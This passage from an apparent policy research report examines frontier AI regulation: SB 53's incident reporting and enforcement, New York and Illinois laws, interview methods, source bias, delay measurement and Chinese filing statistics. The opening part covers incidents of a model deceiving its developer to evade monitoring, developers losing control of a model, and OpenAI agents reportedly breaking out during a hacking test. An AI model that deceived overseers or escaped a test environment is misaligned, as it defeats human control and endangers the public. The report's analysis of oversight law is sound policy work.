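Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require actual harm. They are an injury or death after someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, an injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer would probably not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody got hurt.

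The fourth kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except during evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. This is the most plausible category for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, but the exception may not apply because the test was of hacking skill rather than of whether a model will deceive its developer. The state would still have to show deception and the higher risk.

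The 15-day limit runs from when the developer "discovers" an incident, a term the law does not define, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A company could date the discovery from the first alarming log entry or from the end of its investigation weeks later. An official definition may take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

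#### Capacity to verify

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify them, and that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of SB 53 supports the objection, because it gives OES no power to test a model or demand the data behind a company's summaries. The Attorney General can subpoena a company, but usually needs a reason to investigate.

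Employees could supply the reason, but SB 53 protects only some of them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the protected group to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that Developer A had stopped testing after nine days would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

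The state started with little specialised staff. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found no dedicated regulator, with responsibilities spread across agencies. When Mondaq's article appeared, OES had not yet released its official reporting system and listed only contact details. The Attorney General's office was building its own expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, which draws on a Reuters interview.

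### The enforcement record

No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. California's main action against a frontier developer has relied on older law. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena about wider cybersecurity incidents and risks (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

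Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and of misleading the public. He reportedly claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and engaged in "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices. A court may reject these allegations.

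Older law has practical advantages for the state. Under SB 53, Bonta could seek at most $1 million per violation and would have to tie his case to a missing report, a misleading statement or a promise in OpenAI's framework. A nuisance claim lets him argue directly that the testing was dangerous and ask a court to order changes. If he wins, California will have been stricter in practice than a reader of SB 53 would expect, much as the export control order surprised people who had read only AI statutes.

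The number of incident reports is harder to establish. SB 53 exempts them from public records requests, and the first anonymised summary for the legislature and governor is not due until 2027. A low total would not necessarily mean that few serious events had occurred, because the law's definition of an incident excludes many of them and companies decide when they have discovered an incident.

### New York and Illinois

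New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on frameworks that developers write. It narrows their discretion by requiring them to register, so officials will know whom to supervise, and to report incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. But Kwon and Casper find that the act doesn't require independent verification or protect whistleblowers. New York officials will hear about incidents sooner than California's, but they won't be much better able to check whether a company kept its promises.

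Illinois SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028. Such requirements are contentious. Legislators in California and New York both considered compulsory outside evaluation and then removed it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. California's SB 53 requires developers only to report how far they used outside evaluators.

Under an audit, a company would no longer be the sole judge of its own compliance. An auditor could compare Developer A's nine days with the promised 15, and the company could not settle the matter by reinterpreting its framework on release day. An audit would constrain Developer B much less, because it promised only "appropriate" safeguards. Gallagher makes this point about Anthropic's compliance framework, which she thinks would probably pass an audit because the company designed it to be easy to pass. Auditors may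 push back a little, since they won't want to sign off on words they can't define. Until 2028, though, the requirement only postpones the test of whether companies follow their frameworks.

Someone other than the developer could write the standard. Financial auditors check companies against accounting rules that an independent board writes under a federal regulator's supervision. Gallagher cites a similar proposal for AI by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies work out the methods. Ball, however, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescription is a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point. They have a good case against writing Developer A's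 20% threshold into a statute, where it could be obsolete within months, but their case is weaker against letting an expert body set and revise it.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create a framework for independent AI audits and a registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. On November 18 he published recommendations from a process in which Hadfield was an adviser. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the recommendations would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and would let it order an emergency shutdown. The shutdown power would revive an idea from SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

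The legislature would still have to pass these measures, and Congress could override them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws and, according to Gallagher, proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks in their place.

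## How interviews and inside accounts are gathered and weighed

Much of what outsiders know about the American interventions of June 2026 and China's second filing comes from participants or from reporters who spoke to them. Schwab and colleagues wanted to know what the rules require, so they could map twenty jurisdictions mainly from published documents. A researcher who wants to know why a model came out two weeks late has to ask someone who was there, and that person usually has a reason to tell the story in a particular way.

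### What insiders can add

Insiders can say in what order events happened, which often shows whether the state caused a delay. If a developer postponed a launch on Monday and an official first phoned on Tuesday, the call can't have caused the postponement.

Inside accounts can also describe threats that nobody wrote down. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* relays a report by The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned Sam Altman after OpenAI had told senior officials about its plans for a limited release. Lutnick reportedly warned the company not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies, though no published rule required it. His department had just used export controls against Anthropic, so he may not have needed to mention them. Only someone who heard the call could tell an interviewer whether he did.

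Insiders may know what informal criteria officials apply, or that there aren't any. According to Mint's *US grows anxious over AI, orders Sam Altman to delay GPT 5.6*, companies were unsure whom in the government to brief before a launch, what technical information to share and how early to share it.

Abandoned releases are especially hard to find in documents, because a company that drops a product before submitting it leaves no filing, refusal or delay in a regulator's files. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, report that some companies limited or avoided AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, even when this lost them business.

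### How an interview study works

Hacker, Kilian and Costas did their study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. In September and October 2025 they held 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The interviewees came from start-ups, civil society groups, an association of small technology firms, and companies such as SAP, BMW, the bank N26 and the translation company DeepL.

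The team chose interviewees for variety and had access to the networks of the German AI Association, an industry body. Using those networks probably favoured companies already interested in policy. Researchers can use such a sample to show that something happens, but not to estimate how often.

For frontier AI, a researcher would ideally find officials, lawyers, company staff and testers who had all worked on the same release, because each knows different things about it. A tester may know that a model failed a test but not whether the company delayed the launch to fix the problem. Testers can be willing to talk. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a paper on reporting test results, draws on 12 interviews, including at least two with people who run evaluations for a government.

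In a semi-structured interview, the researcher has a list of topics but can follow up on unexpected answers. Hacker and colleagues prepared an interview guide and a dossier on each organisation, using its website, press releases and position papers. Most interviews lasted 38 to 55 minutes.

Questions about specific events tend to produce better evidence than questions about opinions. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), researchers asked 14 practitioners in the EU about a real data problem that had come to light because of a compliance risk. For a delayed model, comparable questions might be:

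- On what date did you plan to release it, and where did you record that date?
- Who first suggested a delay, and in what words?
- What did you have to change or hand over before officials were satisfied?
- What did you expect to happen if you refused?

If the researcher asked only whether the regime was strict, the answer would mostly reflect how the speaker felt about the regulator.

The *Detective Work* team also talked informally with most participants beforehand to build trust, and stressed that it was not assessing anyone's compliance. A researcher studying actual strictness could not honestly say the same, because the research would partly be about whether companies comply.

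Confidentiality helps researchers recruit interviewees but can make their accounts less detailed. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, kept their 25 interviewees anonymous by default, let them skip questions and offered them their quotes to review. A nervous participant might use the review to soften the most revealing sentence. The interview guide in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) invites people to say when they are not permitted to answer. Researchers should record that response separately from "no", particularly where companies have seen a secret government framework.

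After the interviews, researchers *code* the transcripts, which means labelling passages and grouping the labels. Two people coded the Bertelsmann interviews. They grouped the labels "calculated non-compliance" and "vague compliance" under the theme "strategic adaptations and market shifts", which they placed under the broader heading "implications". A second coder can challenge a doubtful label. In the study of AI researchers, Field coded the themes alone, so nobody measured whether another reader would have found the same ones.

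Hacker and colleagues also checked their interpretation with participants, which can reveal whether the researchers understood them but not whether what they said was right. Some claims are easy to check against documents. The head of research at Empion, an AI company in human resources, said the AI Act was about a thousand pages long, but it fills 144 pages of the EU's Official Journal. She may have been including guidelines and related laws, but a researcher who took the figure literally would overstate the Act's length about sevenfold. N26's estimate that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with German banking rules would take longer to check, though both texts are public.

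Researchers should publish the contradictions that remain after such checks. Companies complained that official guidance was arriving too late, while Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, said that businesses had contributed much to the delays. Hacker and colleagues print both views, much as Bit Wise printed the Chinese lawyers' conflicting accounts.

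### What the Bertelsmann interviews found

Most interviewees supported the AI Act's aims but found it hard to apply. Their accounts suggest that practice was sometimes stricter and sometimes looser than the text. Some companies were reportedly putting off full compliance until supervisors were in place. Empion's head of research said that others "simply ignore" the law because there were no enforcement authorities yet. Bering expected a "de facto enforcement moratorium" even without a formal postponement, because authorities would be lenient at first and short of staff.

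The law affected other companies before most of it applied. Some customers hesitated to use AI at all. Tiplu, a medical software company, described tenders that required suppliers to promise that a product met all legal requirements that "may apply", now and in the future. A supplier that signs such a clause may be promising more than the Act requires.

The phrase "calculated non-compliance" needs care because, in autumn 2025, the high-risk duties were not due to apply until August 2026. A company that waited to comply was not breaking those duties, although some other parts of the Act already applied. The remark about companies that ignore the law is also second-hand, and it came from someone who presented her own company as one of the honest ones.

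A representative of an industrial engineering company came closer to describing the company's own reasoning. The representative mentioned the option of meeting some basic requirements and trusting that the penalties would then be mild, but called this the wrong approach. The study does not name the company, which may be why the representative was willing to discuss the option.

The participants also had something to gain. The Commission was preparing its proposal to simplify the EU's digital laws, which it published in November 2025, so companies had a reason to stress the burden and civil society groups to defend the Act. Compliance staff may have another motive. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research, reports that practitioners often invoke regulatory risk to win support and money inside their companies. Staff who have done this are unlikely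 to tell an interviewer that the law is mild.

Readers should also separate the findings from the recommendations. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that their policy proposals draw on their own professional experience and may differ from what interviewees told them.

### The missing frontier developers

None of the companies the Bertelsmann study names is a frontier developer. It quotes an unnamed "European AI company", but readers can't tell what kind of models that company builds. The study quotes no one from the AI Office or a national regulator, so only the regulated side and its critics describe how officials behaved.

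When companies complained about missing authorities, they mostly meant national ones, which supervise high-risk systems rather than frontier models. A German company's lack of a regulator to contact is therefore weak evidence of how the Commission treats OpenAI. The interviews also ended about nine months before the Commission could fine a model provider.

Field and colleagues showed that it is possible to interview people from frontier developers. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, of whom seven worked at frontier companies and four had previously worked at one. But all eleven were research scientists, and the interviews were about AI that automates AI research. A scientist may know exactly what a model can do without knowing about a phone call that delayed it.

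In seven transcripts, people suggested that government or regulators might stop companies from keeping their most capable models to themselves, and one frontier researcher predicted an FBI raid. These forecasts are evidence of what researchers expected from the government in 2025, not of how it treated developers.

### When an employee does the research

An employee can watch compliance work as it happens instead of hearing about it months later. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) studied an AI start-up where Jarvers was the AI governance officer and about ten people worked in development and related roles. They derived 14 requirements from the AI Act and held a workshop where the development team discussed how to meet them.

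The developers gave priority to requirements that helped users or their own work, and regarded requirements meant for outside verification as box-ticking. This matters for actual strictness because a company can produce every document a regulator asks for without changing its product.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos acknowledge the problems of studying one's own employer. An insider may take the company's assumptions for granted, has to be both employee and researcher, and has a career to consider. An outside researcher helped run the workshop, and Papakyriakopoulos, who was independent of the company, reviewed the research design. The chief technology officer still had to approve the project and helped decide who took part.

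The company's products were not high-risk, so it was preparing voluntarily and had no regulator to satisfy. A similar study at a frontier developer would be much more revealing, since an employee could compare the original release plan with messages from officials. But the company would probably insist on approving the text, and might well withhold approval if the study made the government look bad during a negotiation.

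### Motives and how to check them

The same tests apply to leaked memos, news reports, testimony and company statements. A reader should ask what the source was in a position to know and what it stood to gain.

| Source | Can know | Reason to distort | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | The release plan and what officials asked for | A heavy burden is an argument for lighter rules | A plan dated before officials got involved |
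| Officials | Why they acted | Cooperation sounds better than pressure | Messages they sent at the time |
| Lawyers | Several clients' cases | Difficult cases bring them work, and easy ones may never reach them | Companies that managed without a lawyer |
| Government testers | What a model did in tests | Finding dangers makes their agency look more necessary | Test logs |
| Leaker of a memo | What managers told staff | The leaker may oppose the decision | The full text and other recipients |
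| Anonymous source in the news | Depends on the job | Speaking unnamed can help win an internal dispute | Someone on the other side of that dispute |
| Witness under oath | Events they attended | Their side wants to win | Documents from the other side |
| Company spokesperson | What managers have approved | Customers and investors are listening | What the company tells a court |

An account can be true even if the person giving it has a motive to distort it. Developers may also play down the pressure on them, because they will need the same officials' goodwill for the next release. An account is more convincing when it hurts whoever gives it, as when a company admits that a delay was its own fault.

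The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned military use of AI, not the release of a model, but it left an unusually good record, with several kinds of account to compare. The Pentagon imposed its supply-chain risk label after Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Exame's *Anthropic afirma que estava 'muito próxima' do Departamento de Guerra* (2026) summarises sworn declarations that two Anthropic executives filed on March 20.

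Sarah Heck, Anthropic's policy chief, said under oath that officials had never told the company during the talks that they feared it might disable its technology during an operation. She said the concern first appeared in the government's court filings. She is unlikely to have invented this, because people who lie under oath risk prosecution. But she could speak only about conversations she had attended or heard about, and she works for the company that was suing.

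Anthropic filed an email of March 4 in which Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, told Amodei that the two sides were very close to agreement on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Two days later, Michael said publicly that there was no active negotiation. The email is probably the better guide to the talks on March 4, because he wrote it privately and at the time. But negotiators sometimes call a deal close to encourage a last concession, and the talks may have ended in the two days in between.

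Even the dates need checking. Exame's account implies that the Pentagon formalised the designation on March 3, while Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, says Anthropic received the letter on March 4. Both may be right, but they lead to different timelines, in which Michael sent his email either the day after Anthropic learned of its punishment or the same day.

A company may also stress different things to different audiences. In his March statement, Amodei told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected. In October, Anthropic told an appeals court that American companies risked punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Both claims can be true, but anyone who read only one would misjudge how much pressure the company felt.

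More emails between Amodei and Michael came out on June 30 in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, concludes from them that the two sides disagreed less about access to the models than about who decides how the military uses them. Court records have their own bias, since lawyers choose which messages to submit. They also don't settle every question. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals panel found the Pentagon justified in citing national security.

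Unlike a written declaration, testimony to a parliament lets legislators ask follow-up questions in public. But they rarely have long with a witness, and an official can decline to discuss classified matters. Observers often get only a vague answer about a specific date or request.

### Why a repeated report adds nothing

Several news reports can look like strong evidence when they all come from one source. Suppose that an observer thinks it equally likely that a regime blocks releases and that it doesn't. A report then appears that is four times likelier if the regime blocks releases than if it doesn't. To update, the observer multiplies the odds by four:

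- before any report: 1 to 1, or 50%
- after one report: 4 to 1, or 80%
- after a second, independent report: 16 to 1, or 94%
- after a repetition of the first report: still 4 to 1, or 80%

The repetition changes nothing because a website that summarises the first report would have done so whether or not the report was true.

Many cases fall between full independence and copying. Suppose an independent reporter would publish such a story 80% of the time if the regime blocks releases and 20% of the time if it doesn't. If there is an even chance that the second outlet copied the first, its story is 90% likely if the regime blocks releases and 60% likely if it doesn't. The second story then raises the odds that the regime blocks releases by a factor of only 1.5, from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%.

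Motives can be treated the same way. A developer that wants lighter rules might have an 80% chance of complaining that it was blocked if it was, and a 60% chance if it wasn't. If the probability that it was blocked was 50% before the complaint, the complaint raises it only to 57%.

In the coverage of GPT-5.6, The Decoder relied on The Information, and Mint relied on The Information and Bloomberg, so these four outlets provide at most two independent reports. Both appear to describe the same staff meeting. If different employees spoke to each outlet, they confirm what Altman said there, but not that he described the government's conduct accurately. The reported memo about "customer by customer" approval has the same limitation. A reporter would need a source on the government's side to get an independent account of what officials demanded.

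### Independence and anonymity in a small field

Three interviews at the same developer may add little more than one if all three people heard about a government request from their chief executive. Field and colleagues noticed that participants tended to share the views of their coworkers. Interviewing people at several companies helps, but the companies may use the same law firms, and their employees may read the same news reports and move from one developer to another.

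A few details can identify an interviewee even without a name. Suppose that five developers each have two lawyers who deal with officials. The label "a lawyer at a frontier developer" then fits ten people. If the interviewee also says that the government held back the company's model in June 2026, the label fits only four, because just two companies are publicly known to have had a model held back then. If the interviewee mentions a request instead of a legal order, only two people fit, and officials could easily work out who they are. *Evaluation Cards* identifies its interviewees only by role and region, but it describes some as running evaluations at a "non-regulatory" government agency in North America, and few such agencies exist.

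One remedy is structured disclosure, in which every developer has to answer the same questions after each release. The questions could cover when officials first made contact, which agency they came from, what they asked for, which law they cited, and the planned and actual release dates. If everyone has to answer, nobody can be blamed for volunteering. But companies may be reluctant to report a threat on a form that officials will read, and averages don't hide much in such a small group. If only two releases were late, each company could calculate the other's delay from the published average.

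Researchers can also interview people while their memories are fresh and publish a year or two later, when the officials involved may have changed jobs. By then, however, the findings may be out of date. The Chinese filing process reportedly changed within months, so an account published two years later would be useful as history but not as a guide for companies. As a compromise, researchers could publish the general pattern immediately and the details of each case later.

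A records request can obtain correspondence that no one has volunteered. Emails are particularly useful because officials and companies wrote them before they knew how the case would end. But American agencies can withhold classified material and confidential business information, and Protect Democracy had to sue over the White House's testing framework. The Pentagon emails became public through a lawsuit, and few developers will want to sue a government that can delay their next model.

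Officials who expect their emails to become public may prefer to phone. A call leaves no text but may appear in a calendar or phone log. An interviewer who already knows that an official called at 4 p.m. on a particular day can ask what was said, and a participant will find it harder to claim that the company had decided a week earlier to wait.

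## How delays and official records are measured

Interviews and emails can show that officials asked a developer to wait. To work out how many days the request cost, an observer needs two dates, and usually only one of them is public:

- regulatory delay = actual release date − date on which the developer would have released the model without state involvement

The second date is hypothetical, so outsiders can only estimate it. Official records, such as China's counts of filed AI services, have a similar weakness because they show what officials accepted but not what companies had requested.

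### Estimating the missing date

Companies often miss their own release dates, so even measuring from a date set before officials got involved can overstate the delay that officials caused. If a developer's earlier launches came ten days late on average and its latest came 13 days late, officials may account for only three of those days.

An accidental release can show when a product was ready. In March 2026 Apple briefly switched on Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, for some users in China by accident, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026). The CAC did not accept the filing until July, so the software was at least close to ready about four months before Apple could lawfully offer it.

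Without such evidence, an observer can use the intervals between a developer's earlier releases to estimate when the next one was due. Suppose these intervals were 60, 90 and 120 days, an average of 90, and the next model comes out after 110. That is 20 days later than the average predicts, but the developer once took 120 days without officials causing a delay. A 13-day delay would be impossible to detect this way. If the developer has been releasing models faster over time, the average also sets the expected date too late, which hides part of the delay.

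Observers can also compare the launch dates of the same product in different countries. This works only if the product came out on time somewhere, and companies have many reasons to launch in one market before another.

### The June cases in days

The dates of the American interventions are well documented, but the number of days depends on what one counts.

| What happened | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
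| Mythos 5 unavailable to the first approved US organisations | June 12 | June 26 | 14 |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in force | June 12 | June 30 | 18 |
| Fable 5 unavailable to the public | June 12 | July 1 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 in limited preview until the reported green light | June 26 | July 8 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 in limited preview until public release | June 26 | July 9 | 13 |

The definition above gives Fable 5 a delay of zero, because Anthropic released the model on June 9, before the government interrupted access. The 19 days therefore measure lost availability. Some customers probably lost more, because on June 30 Anthropic promised only to restore Fable 5 "as quickly as possible" on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it capped the model at half of many subscribers' weekly usage until July 7.

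The 13 days for GPT-5.6 are closer to a regulatory delay, but they aren't a pure measure of what the government caused. Let *e* be the number of days by which officials had already pushed back the start of the preview, and *s* the number of days for which OpenAI would have restricted the model anyway:

- delay caused by the government = 13 + *e* − *s*

Sam Altman said OpenAI had been planning an open launch, which implies that it planned no days of restricted access (*s* = 0). Nobody has published evidence about *e*, the number of days by which the start was delayed. If OpenAI had instead planned to start on June 24 with five days of restricted access, the government's share of the delay would be 13 + 2 − 5 = 10 days.

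The preview also gave some customers access to the model. If those customers would have accounted for 20% of its use, the public lost the equivalent of 10.4 days of full access (13 days × 0.8). An accurate calculation would require OpenAI to disclose its usage figures.

### Delays that developers chose

Delays that developers choose can last much longer. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. This delay of about four months was roughly six times as long as the Fable 5 shutdown.

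On September 28 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had planned the release for October. Until a model is released, researchers can measure only how long its delay has lasted so far, and averaging only completed delays would leave out the longest ones.

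The delay looks like OpenAI's own decision, and there is no public evidence that officials asked for it. But the company was already under investigation in California over the Hugging Face attack, and it may have wanted to avoid another incident during the investigation. Government scrutiny can contribute to a delay even when nobody orders it.

Anthropic announced two delays on November 30. It postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, and gave no end date. The six weeks very likely apply to training, as Scripps News, KTVU and Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) report, although Johnson applied them to the release.

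A six-week pause in training may delay the finished model by less than six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some but not all of the lost time. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the pause if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Outsiders can check very little of this. If the delay is exactly six weeks and training begins in January, the original start date was November 20 or later. But "at least six weeks" allows an earlier date, and Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw either date. The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, before its shares went on sale. In it, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month". False statements in a prospectus carry legal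 risk, so the delay was probably real. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before publicly presenting it as a safety measure.

Self-chosen delays are useful for comparison mainly because the company decides when they end. Anthropic will resume releases when its own staff are satisfied with the classifiers. In June, by contrast, Fable 5 came back the day after the government lifted its controls, and GPT-5.6 came out the day after officials reportedly gave it the green light. If OpenAI had been waiting only for its own tests, and these were equally likely to finish on any of the 13 days, the chance of a release on that day would have been about 8% (1 ÷ 13). But officials may have given the green light because OpenAI had just finished its tests, so the timing is only suggestive.

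### Late launches in one region

When a product reaches one region late, the dates can show whether that region's AI law, which people often blame, was in force at the time.

Google opened Bard, its first chatbot, to users in the United States and Britain on March 21, 2023, and to users in the EU on July 13, 114 days later. In June, Ireland's data protection authority, which supervised Google under the EU's general data protection law, said Google had not given it the privacy documents it wanted to see before a launch. The AI Act was still a proposal, so the data protection law was the likely cause of the delay.

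Apple Intelligence reached American iPhones on October 28, 2024, and European ones on March 31, 2025, a lag of 154 days. Apple had blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products. Apple was campaigning against that law, so its explanation needs to be checked against the Mac release. Mac users in the EU could use the features in American English from October. The law's interoperability duties covered iPhones and iPads but not Macs, whereas the AI Act and data protection law made no such distinction. The need for translation can't explain the iPhone delay either, since Apple could have offered the English version on iPhones too.

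This supports Apple's account of which law mattered. It doesn't prove that the law required Apple to wait, because a cautious company may hold a product back while it negotiates what compliance means. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models can't explain either case, because they began to apply only in August 2025. Both cases concern consumer products, so they are weak evidence of how those duties affect the release of a frontier model.

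A regional delay can result from both regulation and a company's own schedule, as with Apple Intelligence in China. Financial Express' *Apple Intelligence gets regulatory nod in China* relays a Reuters report that Apple is using models from Alibaba and Baidu there to comply with Chinese rules. The time Apple spent adapting its software to those models is partly due to regulation, but it would not appear in the CAC's handling time. After the filing went through in mid-July, Apple scheduled a beta version with some of the features for November 4, sixteen weeks later. That wait fits Apple's usual autumn software schedule and probably had little to do with the regulator.

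### What Chinese filing counts show

China publishes more about its approvals than any other government in this report. MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) reports 439 services filed by June 30, 2025, 93 of them in the previous three months. By October 31, 2026, the total was 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

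The table covers the period in between, using figures from MLex, Digital Policy Alert, TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The number for the second half of 2025 and the totals for February and April 2026 are calculated from the published figures.

| Period | Services filed | Average per month | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
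| April–June 2025 | 93 | 31 | 439 |
| July–December 2025 | 309 | 52 | 748 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 24 | 796 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 36 | 868 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 60 | 988 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 62 | 1,112 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 67 | 1,245 |

The monthly rate almost tripled between the start of 2026 and the autumn. Officials may have become faster or less demanding, but companies may also have submitted more services. The long new year holiday probably lowered the figure for January and February.

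ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) also warns that the totals don't equal the number of Chinese models or companies. They leave out the 955 applications that use someone else's filed model and had completed the lighter local registration by the end of October.

The totals probably also include services that no longer exist. Providers can cancel a filing, yet each total since the end of 2025 equals the previous total plus the new filings. Either no provider cancelled in ten months, which seems unlikely in such a crowded market, or the CAC counts every service that has ever completed filing.

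### Why approvals give no pass rate

The CAC doesn't publish the number of applications, so the 93 filings of spring 2025 could come from a lenient system or a strict one. Those 93 acceptances would be 78% of 120 applications but only 31% of 300.

Even with that number, dividing one quarter's acceptances by the same quarter's applications could mislead. Suppose that 100 companies apply in the first quarter and 200 in the second, and that officials accept every application exactly three months later. In the second quarter they accept 100 applications and receive 200, so the pass rate appears to be 50% even though they reject nobody. A researcher would need to follow each quarter's applicants until every one had either been accepted or given up.

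The share of models that have registered can easily be mistaken for the share of applicants that passed. Bit Wise relays a May 2024 estimate by the Chinese technology news outlet 36kr that about 45% of the 305 models in China, or 137, had registered. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public, so the 45% does not show that most applicants failed. Among the other 245 models, the registered share was 56% (137 ÷ 245) if none of the 60 had registered and 31% (77 ÷ 245) if all of them had.

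An unchecked assumption about the academic models therefore changes the figure by 25 percentage points. Other developers may also have had no reason to file, for example because they used a model only internally. Even the 56% is the share of known models that had registered by May 2024, not the share of applicants that succeeded.

### A much larger register

Some descriptions of China's system use far higher numbers. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis by the research firm Trivium China, counted 3,739 registered generative tools in April 2025. Of these, 3,234 came from the older algorithm register, which has the easier filing, and only 505 came from the newer records for generative AI.

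Even the 505 appears to combine two procedures. Subtracting the spring additions from MLex's totals for June 2025 leaves 346 filed services and 159 locally registered applications at the end of March, which add up to exactly 505. Only the 346 services had gone through the harder filing, and they make up less than a tenth of Trivium's headline number.

Mixing up the registers would distort an estimate of strictness. Trivium reports that the CAC was approving about 250 to 300 tools a month, whereas only 31 services a month completed the harder filing that spring. Using the larger figure as the pace of model approvals would overstate that pace by a factor of eight to ten.

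The larger register is useful for other questions, such as where companies are building AI products, but its entries are also records rather than models. Baidu has two entries for its ERNIE model, one for the consumer app and one for the business service. Trivium found 66 records for Alibaba and its affiliates and only three for DeepSeek, whose models had drawn worldwide attention that year.

### Records that would help most

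The most useful addition would be a submission date and an acceptance date for every filing, including those still pending. The only official handling time available is Beijing's average, which GMT8 Press reported has fallen from four months to two. Because the city offers one-on-one guidance, companies may do some of the work before the measured period begins. An average based on completed filings would also leave out companies that are still waiting. If eight of ten filings take two months and the other two are still pending after ten months, the average for completed filings is two months, but the average wait for all ten is already 3.6 months and rising.

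If the CAC published only the number of pending applications, outsiders could still estimate the wait. In a queue that is neither growing nor shrinking, and where applicants leave only by being accepted:

- average wait = pending applications ÷ acceptances per month

At the autumn rate of about 67 a month, 134 pending applications would mean an average wait of two months, and 400 would mean six. For the United States, where there are few cases, the equivalent record would be a list of reviewed models with the dates when officials received each one, finished testing it and told the developer their answer.

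Withdrawals matter because Chinese companies can't formally fail. A company that gives up after four rounds of testing looks the same in the published record as one that never applied. Some companies withdraw for commercial reasons, so regulators would need to ask companies why they withdrew. A company that hopes to apply again may not answer frankly.

Requests for changes would show what officials care about. Two developers may each wait 60 days, one because it had to retrain its model at officials' request and the other because its file sat unread. Regulators could publish the number of requests by subject, such as political content, privacy or cybersecurity, without revealing the test questions.

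Staff numbers would limit how thorough the reviews can be. Suppose that 20 people in all of China test models for filings and that each works 20 days a month. Together they have 400 working days for about 67 accepted services, or six days each, and less after handling resubmissions and unsuccessful applicants. Six days is enough to ask a chatbot a long list of sensitive questions and read the answers, but probably too short to find out whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon.
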